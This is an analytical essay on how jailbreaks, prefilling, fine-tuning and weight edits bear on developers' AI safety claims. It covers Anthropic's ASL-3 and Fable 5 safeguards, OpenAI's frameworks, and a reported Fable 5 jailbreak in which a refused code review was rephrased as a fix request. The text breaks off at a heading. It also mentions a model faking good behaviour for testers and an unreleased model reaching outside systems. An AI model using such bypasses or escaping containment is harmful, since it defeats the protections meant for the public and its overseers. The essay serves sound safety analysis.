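# Whether jailbreaks, fine-tuning and weight changes count against a claim that an AI model is safe

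## What does it mean to say that a model is safe?

A safety claim is a statement that an AI model, or a product that contains one, will not cause a named kind of harm, or will cause it only rarely, under some range of conditions. Developers of large language models make such claims when they release a model. A language model continues a prompt by computing how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, picking one, and repeating. Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers it uses to compute those likelihoods. After training a model on very large amounts of text, developers train it further to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. Many also add filters, account checks and monitoring. All these measures, including the refusal training, are called safeguards.

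Attackers often get past safeguards. Some write a jailbreak, an input that makes the model or its filters allow what they should block. Others write the first words of the model's answer, retrain the model on new examples, or edit its weights. People then argue over whether the developer's claim was false. They may agree on what happened and still disagree about the claim, because "this model is safe" leaves out most of the information needed to check it.

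Engineers usually specify what something must withstand, and under what conditions, before they test it. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a metal rod. A manufacturer rates the rod for a certain load, for a certain time, within a certain range of temperatures, and an inspector can check each of these. The same rod may pass for one application and fail for another. Language models come with no such rating, and the essay concludes that anyone who calls one safe without saying what people can and cannot use it for is confused about the word. A commenter objected that a rod is exactly as strong whether or not somebody has written a standard for it. That seems right, but a specification still gives the inspector something to test.

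Safety engineers treat larger systems the same way. They assess a self-driving car within an "operational design domain", which fixes the road layout, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts this with safety work on frontier models, which is typically done without a specific application in mind. A general-purpose model's closest equivalent to a design domain is its intended use, the use for which its developer offers it. The bare claim that a language model is safe leaves out which harm is meant, which inputs and users could cause it, what access those users have, and how often it occurs.

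### The claim as a formula

A complete claim can take this form:

**For every x in D: P(H(y) = 1 | x, W) ≤ e**

To say that a model with weights W is safe on a domain D means that, for every input x in D, the probability of harmful output is at most e. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines the same probability for one fixed prompt. Conversely, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) defines an input as a successful attack if the probability of harmful output exceeds some ε.

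- **x** is everything the model reads before it starts to answer: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the user's latest message.
- **D** is the set of inputs that the claim covers. It might contain only plain questions, or every text that anyone could type.
- **W** is the weights, as the developer released them.
- **y** is the output. The model picks tokens partly at random, so the same x can lead to different outputs.
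- **H** is a judge that returns 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other. It can be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human reader. The kind of harm enters the claim here.
- **e** is the highest probability of harm that the claim allows for any one answer.

The formula has no symbol for the user. A user's identity and access matter because they determine which x the user can send and whether the user can also change y or W. The input may also come from someone other than the user. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues distinguish malicious users from malicious third parties, who might plant text in an email that an honest user's assistant later reads. A claim about honest users therefore still has to account for hostile inputs.

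A claim that "the model" is safe may refer to the model alone or to a product that also filters its output. Anthropic, for example, runs separate AI systems called safety classifiers alongside its Claude Fable 5 model, and describes them as one part of a set of safeguards that also includes access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. For such a product, the useful measure is the probability that harmful output reaches the user, which can be far lower than the probability that the model alone writes it.

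The value of e is hard to establish. Nazeri and colleagues note that when a model samples its words, the probability of harm is rarely exactly zero, so "never" is a strong claim even when nobody is attacking the model. Nobody can calculate the exact probability, because the number of possible outputs is the size of the vocabulary raised to the power of the output's length, so testers sample instead. If n answers to one prompt are all harmless, the standard upper bound on the probability of harm, at 99 percent confidence, is 1 − 0.005^(1/n). A thousand harmless answers lower the bound to about half a percent. Lowering it to one in a million takes roughly 5.3 million harmless answers, all to that single prompt. The result also depends on the sampling settings. In one example from Nazeri and colleagues, a model produced no harmful samples at one level of randomness and four at a higher one.

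A single refusal is weaker evidence still. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests. All four refused every request when they always chose the most likely next token. The researchers then followed other likely continuations and added up the probability of the harmful ones, which came to 0.4 percent for each of two Qwen models and 21 percent for a Mistral model. Even when e is small, the risk grows with repeated attempts. If each answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful, someone who asks a thousand times has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer, so a claim about persistent users also needs a limit on attempts.

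A model that is safe on average may still not be safe "for every x". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1 percent chance of seeing the failure, while an attacker deliberately searches for it. Nobody can search every input, so Kapoor and colleagues measure the highest probability of harm among the prompts that an attacker has found within a given budget. With 18 known jailbreak templates, this probability was about 91 percent for the two Qwen models and 78 percent for the Mistral model. The Qwen models were much safer than the Mistral model on plain requests but somewhat less safe under the templates, so we can't say which is safer without specifying D.

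A threat model fixes D for hostile inputs by describing the attacker against whom the claim has to hold. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues break this description down into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either unfalsifiable or trivially false. It is trivially false if any attacker counts, since one with enough access can change the weights. It is unfalsifiable if the defender can answer each new attack by saying that the claim didn't cover that kind. A statement of intended use describes people who are not trying to break anything, so a developer can state either one without remembering to state the other.

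### Four routes to harmful output

Each kind of attack changes a different part of the formula.

A jailbreak changes only the input x. The weights stay as released, and the model writes the whole answer. The attacker has found an input for which the probability of harm is high, so whether the jailbreak counts against the safety claim depends only on whether that input belongs to D.

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of y, an opening a, and the model continues from there. The formula limits the probability of harm given x, whereas prefilling shows the probability of harm given both x and a. The first probability is at least the second multiplied by the chance that the model would write a by itself. Suppose that chance is one in ten million, and that the model continues a with something harmful nine times in ten. Answers that begin with a then add only 0.00000009 to the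 probability of harm without prefilling, which is well below an e of one in a million. So a prefilling attack can work nearly every time on a model that almost never produces the same text by itself. A developer could still write the claim so that D includes half-finished answers, since the model computes its next token from both the prompt and the answer so far.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples, replaces W with new weights W′. Direct editing also produces new weights, but the attacker changes chosen parts of W instead of letting training change all of them. (A related method leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal signals while it runs.) The formula as written implies nothing about W′. To cover retrained and edited copies, a developer would have to extend it to every x in D and every W′ that an attacker can reach from W with a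 stated amount of data and computing.

No open-weight model in the largest recent comparison would meet a demanding definition of safety that requires it to withstand tampering. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models whose weights anyone can download, including five that had received extra training to resist attacks. For every model, at least one kind of tampering produced a score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully the model complies with harmful requests. The researchers counted only attacks that did not lower the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth.

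Who can use these routes depends on how the developer distributes the model. Anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model can use all four, while people who only chat with a copy on someone else's website can use just the first.

Anyone with an account can attempt a jailbreak on a closed model. Prefilling is available only where the developer's programming interface allows it. Anthropic's *Create a Message* documentation explains that if the last message in a request is in the assistant's role, the response continues directly from that text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that both of those models return an error instead, so outside customers cannot prefill their responses. To fine-tune a closed model, a customer sends examples to the developer, who runs the training and can inspect the data. OpenAI is closing its self-serve version of this service.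 Organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. Direct editing requires possession of the weights, so only the developer's own staff or a thief could do it to a closed model.

### Three claims against the four routes

A developer could make three claims about the same model: that it never helps make a weapon, that it does not help ordinary users make one, and that it resists any universal jailbreak found in 1,000 hours of expert work. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines it more strictly, as a mechanical way of rewriting any question so that the model answers as it would without safeguards. The events in the table are invented.

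| Event | "Never helps make a weapon" | "Does not do so for ordinary users" | "Resists any universal jailbreak found in 1,000 expert hours" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack: a student's plain question gets a weapon-related answer | Refuted | Refuted | Untouched |
| Jailbreak: an expert gets one such answer after 40 hours | Refuted | Untouched | Untouched, since one answer is not a universal technique |
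| Jailbreak: experts find a universal technique after 600 hours | Refuted | Untouched, until the technique spreads | Refuted |
| Prefilling: a programmer writes the opening and the model completes it | Refuted, if the completion counts as the model's help | Untouched, since chat users cannot do this | Unclear: could the experts prefill? |
| Fine-tuning: someone retrains a copy, which then complies | Unclear: is the copy still "the model"? | Untouched, unless an ordinary business did it by accident | Untouched, since the experts attacked other weights |
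| Direct editing: someone alters a copy, which then complies | Unclear, for the same reason | Untouched, unless ordinary users receive the copy | Untouched, for the same reason |

The 600-hour jailbreak refutes the third claim but not the second, while the student's question refutes the second but not the third. If the experts had needed 1,400 hours, the jailbreak would have refuted neither. The accident in the fine-tuning row could happen, because even training on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, as Hossain and colleagues note.

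The table does not define "ordinary", so it is unclear whether someone who pastes in a jailbreak from a web forum counts as an ordinary user. The student's question refutes the second claim only if "does not" means "never". If the developer meant "in fewer than one answer in a million", one bad answer is only evidence about the rate.

### Claims about safeguards and claims about values

All three claims in the table concern misuse, which is harm that a person tries to cause with the model's help. Misalignment is harm that comes from the model's own aims or values. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates the two by their adversary, which is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment.

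A safeguard claim is about whether people can get harmful help from a product, while a value claim is about what the model is disposed to do and why. A filter that catches every harmful answer fully supports a safeguard claim but provides no evidence about the model's values. A model with no disposition to cause harm might still give something dangerous to a user with a convincing cover story. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) go further in *Misalignment or misuse?*, arguing that a future general AI that did what people wanted would for that reason carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk.

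The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lists safeguards against malicious users separately from safeguards against a misaligned model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, quotes the standard for each and objects that "sufficiently" minimizing a risk could fit any level of danger. The standard for misalignment requires safeguards that would hold even if the model's values were bad, so it is not a claim about the model's values.

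A claim about safeguards can depend on an assumption about the model's behaviour. Clymer and colleagues set out an example safety case, a structured argument that risk from a product stays below a threshold. Their attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they measure the strength of the safeguards by how long a team of testers needs to get harmful requests answered. One step in the argument is that the model behaves the same way in testing as it will after release, and is not faking good behaviour for the testers. If that step fails, the testers' times may not show how hard it will be for the novice to get past the safeguards.

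The formula suits safeguard claims better than value claims. H can determine whether a text would help somebody build a weapon, but not the model's motive for writing it, so a value claim always needs a further inference from behaviour. A jailbreak is therefore directly relevant to a safeguard claim, but it is relevant to a value claim only if some argument connects them.

### What people count as a refutation

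Developers seldom specify every term of a safety claim, and people fill in the missing terms differently. One view is that every obtainable output counts. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argue for this view on the grounds that if advanced models must be aligned to prevent an existential catastrophe, as some researchers believe, an attack that made such a model misaligned even once would be devastating. Others hold that forced output does not count, because a user who writes half the harmful answer, or retrains the model until it complies, has produced the harm themselves.

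A common view in computer security is that a defence should be judged only against attackers specified in advance. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply this view to image classifiers, whose developers might claim that a defence withstands changes to a picture up to a certain size on one measure. They write that an attack whose changes are small on some other measure "is not a break of the defense", but they still consider it useful research because it may show that the defence has little practical value.

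Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property*, doubt that the question makes sense for a model alone. A phishing email, for example, can be an ordinary email apart from the page it links to, and the model that writes the email never sees that page. In the terms of the formula, no judge H that reads only the text can tell the harmful case from the harmless one. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but not the blanket statement. It argues that some protections make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that deciding which belongs where takes skill and careful thought.

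## What do developers say their safety claims cover?

In May 2025, Anthropic stated several limits on its safety claims in writing when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models had. These safeguards belonged to level 3 of the company's AI Safety Levels, or ASL-3. They included deployment measures, which aim to stop users from getting dangerous help from the model, and security measures, which aim to stop anyone from stealing its weights. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 as a precaution, without having determined that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need it.

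### Which jailbreaks ASL-3 covers

The deployment measures concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic wanted to prevent the model from helping with long, complete weapons projects beyond what people could already manage without a language model. In its announcement, it wrote that it was not trying to address other kinds of harm, stop jailbreaks that are not universal, or keep people from extracting single, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. Getting Opus 4 to write a phishing email or give one answer about a toxin therefore doesn't refute the ASL-3 claim. The measures are aimed at universal jailbreaks, but Anthropic also expected people to discover new jailbreaks, so it can't have meant that nobody would ever find a universal one.

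Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a longer report from the same month, explains the focus on universal jailbreaks. Biosecurity experts told the company that making such a weapon takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently has at least one step where people get stuck. A model would add most to the risk by helping someone repeatedly over a long period. That person would have to get past the safeguards many times, so a jailbreak that works on only one question would be of little use. Some jailbreaks also make the model much less capable, and Anthropic considers those unlikely to help an attacker.

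This reasoning is convincing for single facts that anyone can look up, but less so when applied to every non-universal jailbreak. If a project has one especially difficult step, a jailbreak that works only on questions about that step could still matter a great deal.

The central ASL-3 safeguards are Constitutional Classifiers, which are safety classifiers that run during the conversation. The announcement says they block CBRN information, but according to a footnote in the longer report, they initially covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic was still considering whether to extend them to some of the other CBRN weapons. Anthropic also exempts some vetted organisations from certain blocks, because legitimate scientists sometimes need the same information. In the report's conclusion, Anthropic says it is not declaring "total assurance" against the threats the report describes.

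### The standard behind the announcement

Anthropic introduced these measures to meet a standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 2.2 of the policy (2025) requires the safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". On its own, that phrase seems to cover any determined attacker.

The test for it is narrower and relies on red-teaming, in which people attack a product on the developer's behalf to find its weaknesses. The red-teaming must show that attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous information from any generally accessible system. The information counts only if it would greatly increase their ability to cause catastrophic harm, compared with the other tools they could use. In the formula from the previous section, "realistic" limits the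 set of inputs D, "consistently" allows a higher probability of harm e, and the comparison with other tools changes what the judge H counts as harmful.

In a footnote, Anthropic leaves open how many hours the red-teamers should spend, what access they should have and what result counts as a pass. It explains that a sensible threshold depends on other things, such as how well the company monitors its product and how fast it responds to jailbreaks. Under a separate criterion, it must find and fix jailbreaks before they meaningfully help an adversary, and the ASL-3 report gives a target of days to weeks for strengthening the classifiers. A product can therefore meet the standard while somebody has a working jailbreak for it. To show that the product fails, a critic would need evidence that attackers can get seriously useful help consistently, or that Anthropic is too slow to stop them.

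In the same footnote, Anthropic says it expects fine-tuning to make safeguards easy to bypass or remove. If it published the weights, or let untrusted users fine-tune the model without moderation, the red-teaming tests might be difficult or impossible to pass. This implies that retrained copies would count against a safety claim, and that a developer who offers such access may be unable to claim robustness at all. Anthropic's claim about deployment depends on its control over who can retrain the model.

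Neither this text nor the May 2025 announcement mentions prefilling. Where an interface allows prefilling, a realistic attacker can use it, so it seems fair to include it in the test. Outside customers of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 cannot prefill, so the question hardly applies to them.

### Who might steal the weights

The policy covers theft in its security standard, which lists the thieves that Anthropic should be able to stop. They include criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with known methods. The list leaves out state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic justifies this by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not make these groups meaningfully more dangerous.

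Version 2.2 also narrowed the standard so that it no longer covers theft by some of Anthropic's own staff. Earlier wording had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excludes all sophisticated insiders, defined as anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them. These employees are the best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote. It took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3.

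According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the weapons threat that ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Anthropic also judged that employees who could steal the weights did not add much to the risk because there were few of them.

That argument concerns how likely a theft is, but a single thief who published the weights would give many people an unguarded model at once. The ASL-3 report notes that stolen weights would allow the unmonitored, repeated exchanges that are central to the threat. A theft by a trusted engineer would not show that Anthropic had failed to meet its ASL-3 security standard, although it would defeat the standard's purpose.

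### The policy since its 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own, because competitors with weaker protections might move ahead.

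This separation affects which claims a jailbreak can refute. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights. That will probably require safeguards that are hard to get around "reliably, sustainably" with jailbreaks. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but says it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

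The recommendation to the industry is much more demanding for models that could help a well-funded team develop new weapons. Even attackers with money and staff should be unlikely to jailbreak these models reliably, or to cause catastrophic harm with stolen or modified weights. At this level, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. Unlike the industry recommendation, the summary of Anthropic's plan does not mention modified weights.

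Anthropic's recommendation for models that could automate AI research covers even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. So Anthropic thinks developers should eventually be able to withstand the people it excluded in 2025, though it does not guarantee that it can reach that standard alone.

### What Anthropic promised for Claude Fable 5

The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which became the main concern when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Readers have to look in other documents to find what Anthropic's cybersecurity claim covers. In the launch post, Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model it had "made safe for general use".

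The claim is about the product, not just the weights. Anthropic also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a competing model, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. A flagged request can still get an answer, so the safeguards mostly limit access to Fable 5's additional abilities.

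In biology and chemistry, Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of weapons questions, but Fable 5 hands over most requests on these subjects. Anthropic said it no longer trusts the narrow set because newer models are better at real scientific tasks and well-resourced attackers might use them for dangerous research.

The launch post reports tests of the cyber safeguards against different kinds of attacker. In Anthropic's own evaluations, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, but nobody tried to evade the safeguards. An outside partner sent single harmful requests, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. In another internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short task and could go back and try again when blocked. According to the post, Fable 5 resisted this attacker better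 than earlier models did. On more complex and realistic tasks, Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the released product.

In an external bug bounty, participants spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Specialist red-teaming organisations had not found one for long tasks either. However, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had made progress towards one in a brief initial period. Anthropic wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them widely.

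A thousand hours is roughly half a year of full-time work for one person, or two hours each for 500 people. Attackers around the world could spend that much time on a popular model within days of its release. The bounty supports the claim that a universal jailbreak was hard to find, but not that one would stay undiscovered for long. The AI Security Institute's progress is another reason for caution, because it seems to have achieved more than the bounty with a small amount of skilled effort. The launch post does not discuss prefilling, fine-tuning or theft of the weights.

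### What the cyber classifiers try to block

After the US government restricted Fable 5 and Anthropic made it available again, Anthropic published a detailed list of what these classifiers should and should not block. The company sorts requests into four categories and lists some activities the classifiers do not cover at all.

| Category | Intended treatment | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Block all requests | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, creating and spreading malware |
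| High-risk dual use | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted people | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find |
| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, but still block a large share as a precaution | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find |
| Benign use | Allow, and treat any block as a probable mistake | Secure coding, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it |
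| Out of scope | Leave to other safeguards, or allow | Scams that involve no malware, cheating in games, solving captchas, stealing from crypto wallets |

"Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders. A company may pay someone to break into its network so that it can find and repair weaknesses, and a criminal would use many of the same techniques. The two cases differ in who is asking and with whose permission, which a classifier usually can't determine from the text.

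Anthropic sets the classifiers to block more than they need to. It calls the extra part a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A jailbreak can therefore get past a block and still produce something that Anthropic never considered highly concerning, such as a list of simple flaws that other models would also have found. In that case, the classifiers have failed only to keep the extra margin. They have failed at their stated purpose if the user obtains working ransomware. An outsider who sees Fable 5 refuse a request and then answer it after a jailbreak has to examine the answer to tell which kind of failure occurred.

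The boundary can also move without any change to Fable 5. Finding a particular kind of flaw counts as high-risk if no other widely available model can find it, and as low-risk once several competitors can. This makes sense as a measure of the additional danger from Fable 5, but it means that a jailbreak that counts against the safeguards now may not count against them later.

The list came after the dispute, so it is weak evidence of what people should have understood in June. The launch post explained that the classifiers covered exploitation and offensive cyber tasks more broadly, but it did not set out these categories. Anthropic also notes that the classifiers may change in response to feedback, so anyone who judges a jailbreak against the list needs to check which version applied at the time.

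### Which jailbreaks earn a bounty

A company running a bug bounty programme pays outsiders to report flaws, so it has to specify what counts as a flaw. The programme described in the ASL-3 report pays for universal jailbreaks that evade the real-time defences, and the company judges them on a set of test questions about the weapons threat. The programme does not pay for an isolated harmful answer, which matches the company's decision to exclude non-universal jailbreaks from the ASL-3 claim.

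Anthropic opened a programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic does not consider every successful trick a security problem. One example it gives is a technique that makes Claude reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives the model. Anthropic publishes those instructions and does not try to stop people from extracting them.

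A bounty shows how well the safeguards withstand the kind of people who take part. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all of its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

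Anthropic originally set the goal because it might need to stop attackers more sophisticated than its existing tests, including the bounty, could simulate. It had state-sponsored groups in mind. A lack of bounty reports is therefore better evidence about skilled individuals than about a government team. The bounty also depends on participants reporting what they find, and someone who plans to use or sell a universal jailbreak has a reason not to.

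### How OpenAI states its commitments

OpenAI's commitments depend on a model's capability and stage of development. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI does not release a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical capability during development, OpenAI has to apply safeguards at that point, whether or not it plans to release the model.

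That wording is vague, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out, so someone with a working jailbreak cannot tell whether it refutes the claim. Anthropic's exclusion of non-universal jailbreaks is much easier to apply, but it also favors Anthropic because a large class of successful attacks does not count.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses legal categories to define the models and the catastrophic or "systemic" risks it covers. It applies to covered models that OpenAI has released, and in some cases to models that only its staff use, when the risk comes from getting around oversight. Its safety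 claim therefore covers deployment and oversight, which is much broader than resistance to jailbreaks.

These rules have been changing. In August 2026, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. During internal cyber tests, an unreleased model had accessed systems outside the company. No customer had jailbroken the model, so the incident bears on whether OpenAI can contain its models, not on how well a released product resists misuse.

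Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person directing each step. The rating describes this ability, while the safety claim is about whether the safeguards keep people from using it. The same jailbreak would matter more on Astra than on a weak model, even if OpenAI described both sets of safeguards in the same words.

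OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity nobody has dealt with before. Its guidelines concern training, including how to investigate incidents of misalignment, so a customer's jailbreak of a finished product would not by itself refute a case that a training run was safe.

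OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes different protections for each stage of a model's development and use. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments. When its staff start to use a model, the company tests the model's alignment and watches its behaviour closely. After release, it aims to protect against misuse and misalignment at scale. An attack by a member of the public mainly tests the protections used after release, but a model that escapes its sandbox would count against the containment claim even if no user could jailbreak it.

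### Headline wording and stated limits

In its headline claim for Fable 5, Anthropic said it had made the model safe for general use. Further down the same page, it wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. Both statements can be true only if "safe" allows for some jailbreaks, provided they are hard to find and Anthropic can respond in time. Few people would understand that from the headline alone, but the post states the limit openly.

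The ASL-3 limits are more scattered. The announcement excludes non-universal jailbreaks, a footnote in the longer report limits the classifiers to biological weapons, and the policy excludes the employees with the easiest access to the weights. A critic who cites a single jailbreak as proof that ASL-3 failed has misread the claim. But a company that wants people to judge it by its stated limits should put them next to the claim.

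Clearer wording would still not tell readers how dangerous a model becomes if its safeguards fail. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should report test results both with and without safeguards. Results without safeguards show what an attacker could obtain through a jailbreak, fine-tuning or stolen weights, while results with them show whether the safeguards work, including against people who try to defeat them. If a model appears safe because it knows little that is dangerous, a more capable successor with the same safeguards might not be safe.

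FAR.AI illustrated the point with four models, now several generations old. Its researchers lacked access to versions without safeguards, so they measured dangerous chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough that the models would answer them. They rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make, and measured how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o would have looked equally risky on the knowledge test alone, since both answered 70 to 75 percent of the questions correctly. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with fewer than 15 percent.

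Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15 percent, but they scored lower on the knowledge questions, at 55 and 45 percent. By FAR.AI's reasoning, these two might have been safe even with broader access, whereas o1 seemed safe only while OpenAI controlled the weights. FAR.AI chose its cut-off points arbitrarily and did not present the exercise as a formal safety evaluation. The example still shows that models with similar refusal rates can differ in what an attacker would gain by removing the safeguards.

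Developers' reporting at the time was uneven. FAR.AI found that OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had reported on the dangerous capabilities of versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, but not on how well the safeguards worked. Google had published results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards in place. Meta had said little more than that it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious people could do with Llama 3.1. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for its R1 model.

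Anthropic's 2025 policy required its staff to assume that jailbreaks and theft were possible, and to test dangerous capabilities on models without refusal training. FAR.AI's proposal would make more of the results of such tests public. Developers would at least disclose whether a model exceeds a dangerous capability threshold that they had set in advance. Government AI security institutes would also get access, under strict security, to the versions without safeguards to check the companies' claims.

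Results on a model's dangerous abilities and on how often it refuses in ordinary tests still wouldn't measure how much effort it takes to get past the refusals. Two products could have the same results on both, yet attackers could need an afternoon to break one and months to break the other.

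## What happened when a government acted on one jailbreak?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted access to the model because of a reported jailbreak. At launch, Anthropic had called Fable 5 safe for general use but also written that ruling out universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. Officials and the company disagreed about what one successful jailbreak proved.

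### From release to return

The Center for AI Safety recounts in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but considered the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. Selected organisations could use it for defence through Project Glasswing. On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of these organisations and released Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to the public.

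Two days later, Amazon told the administration that Amazon researchers had jailbroken the new model. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, as Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Nobody has fully explained why Amazon was testing Fable 5, though a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

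Officials spent hours on Friday, 12 June, trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, citing a national security threat but no details. At 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. According to Nolan, the US government had never used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

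On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Most of the public information about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic gave her a copy and asked for her opinion. She described the tests in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on the website of her company, Luta Security.

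The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and wrote some new code with deliberate ones. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but when they asked it to fix the code instead, it did so. The researchers then turned its output, in several manual steps, into scripts for testing whether the fixes worked.

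A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could learn where a program is weak by asking a model to fix it (Kahn, *Fix this code*, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris's post mentions only scripts for testing the repairs. Both may be describing the same code, because one way to test a repair is to attempt the attack it should prevent.

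### The administration's case

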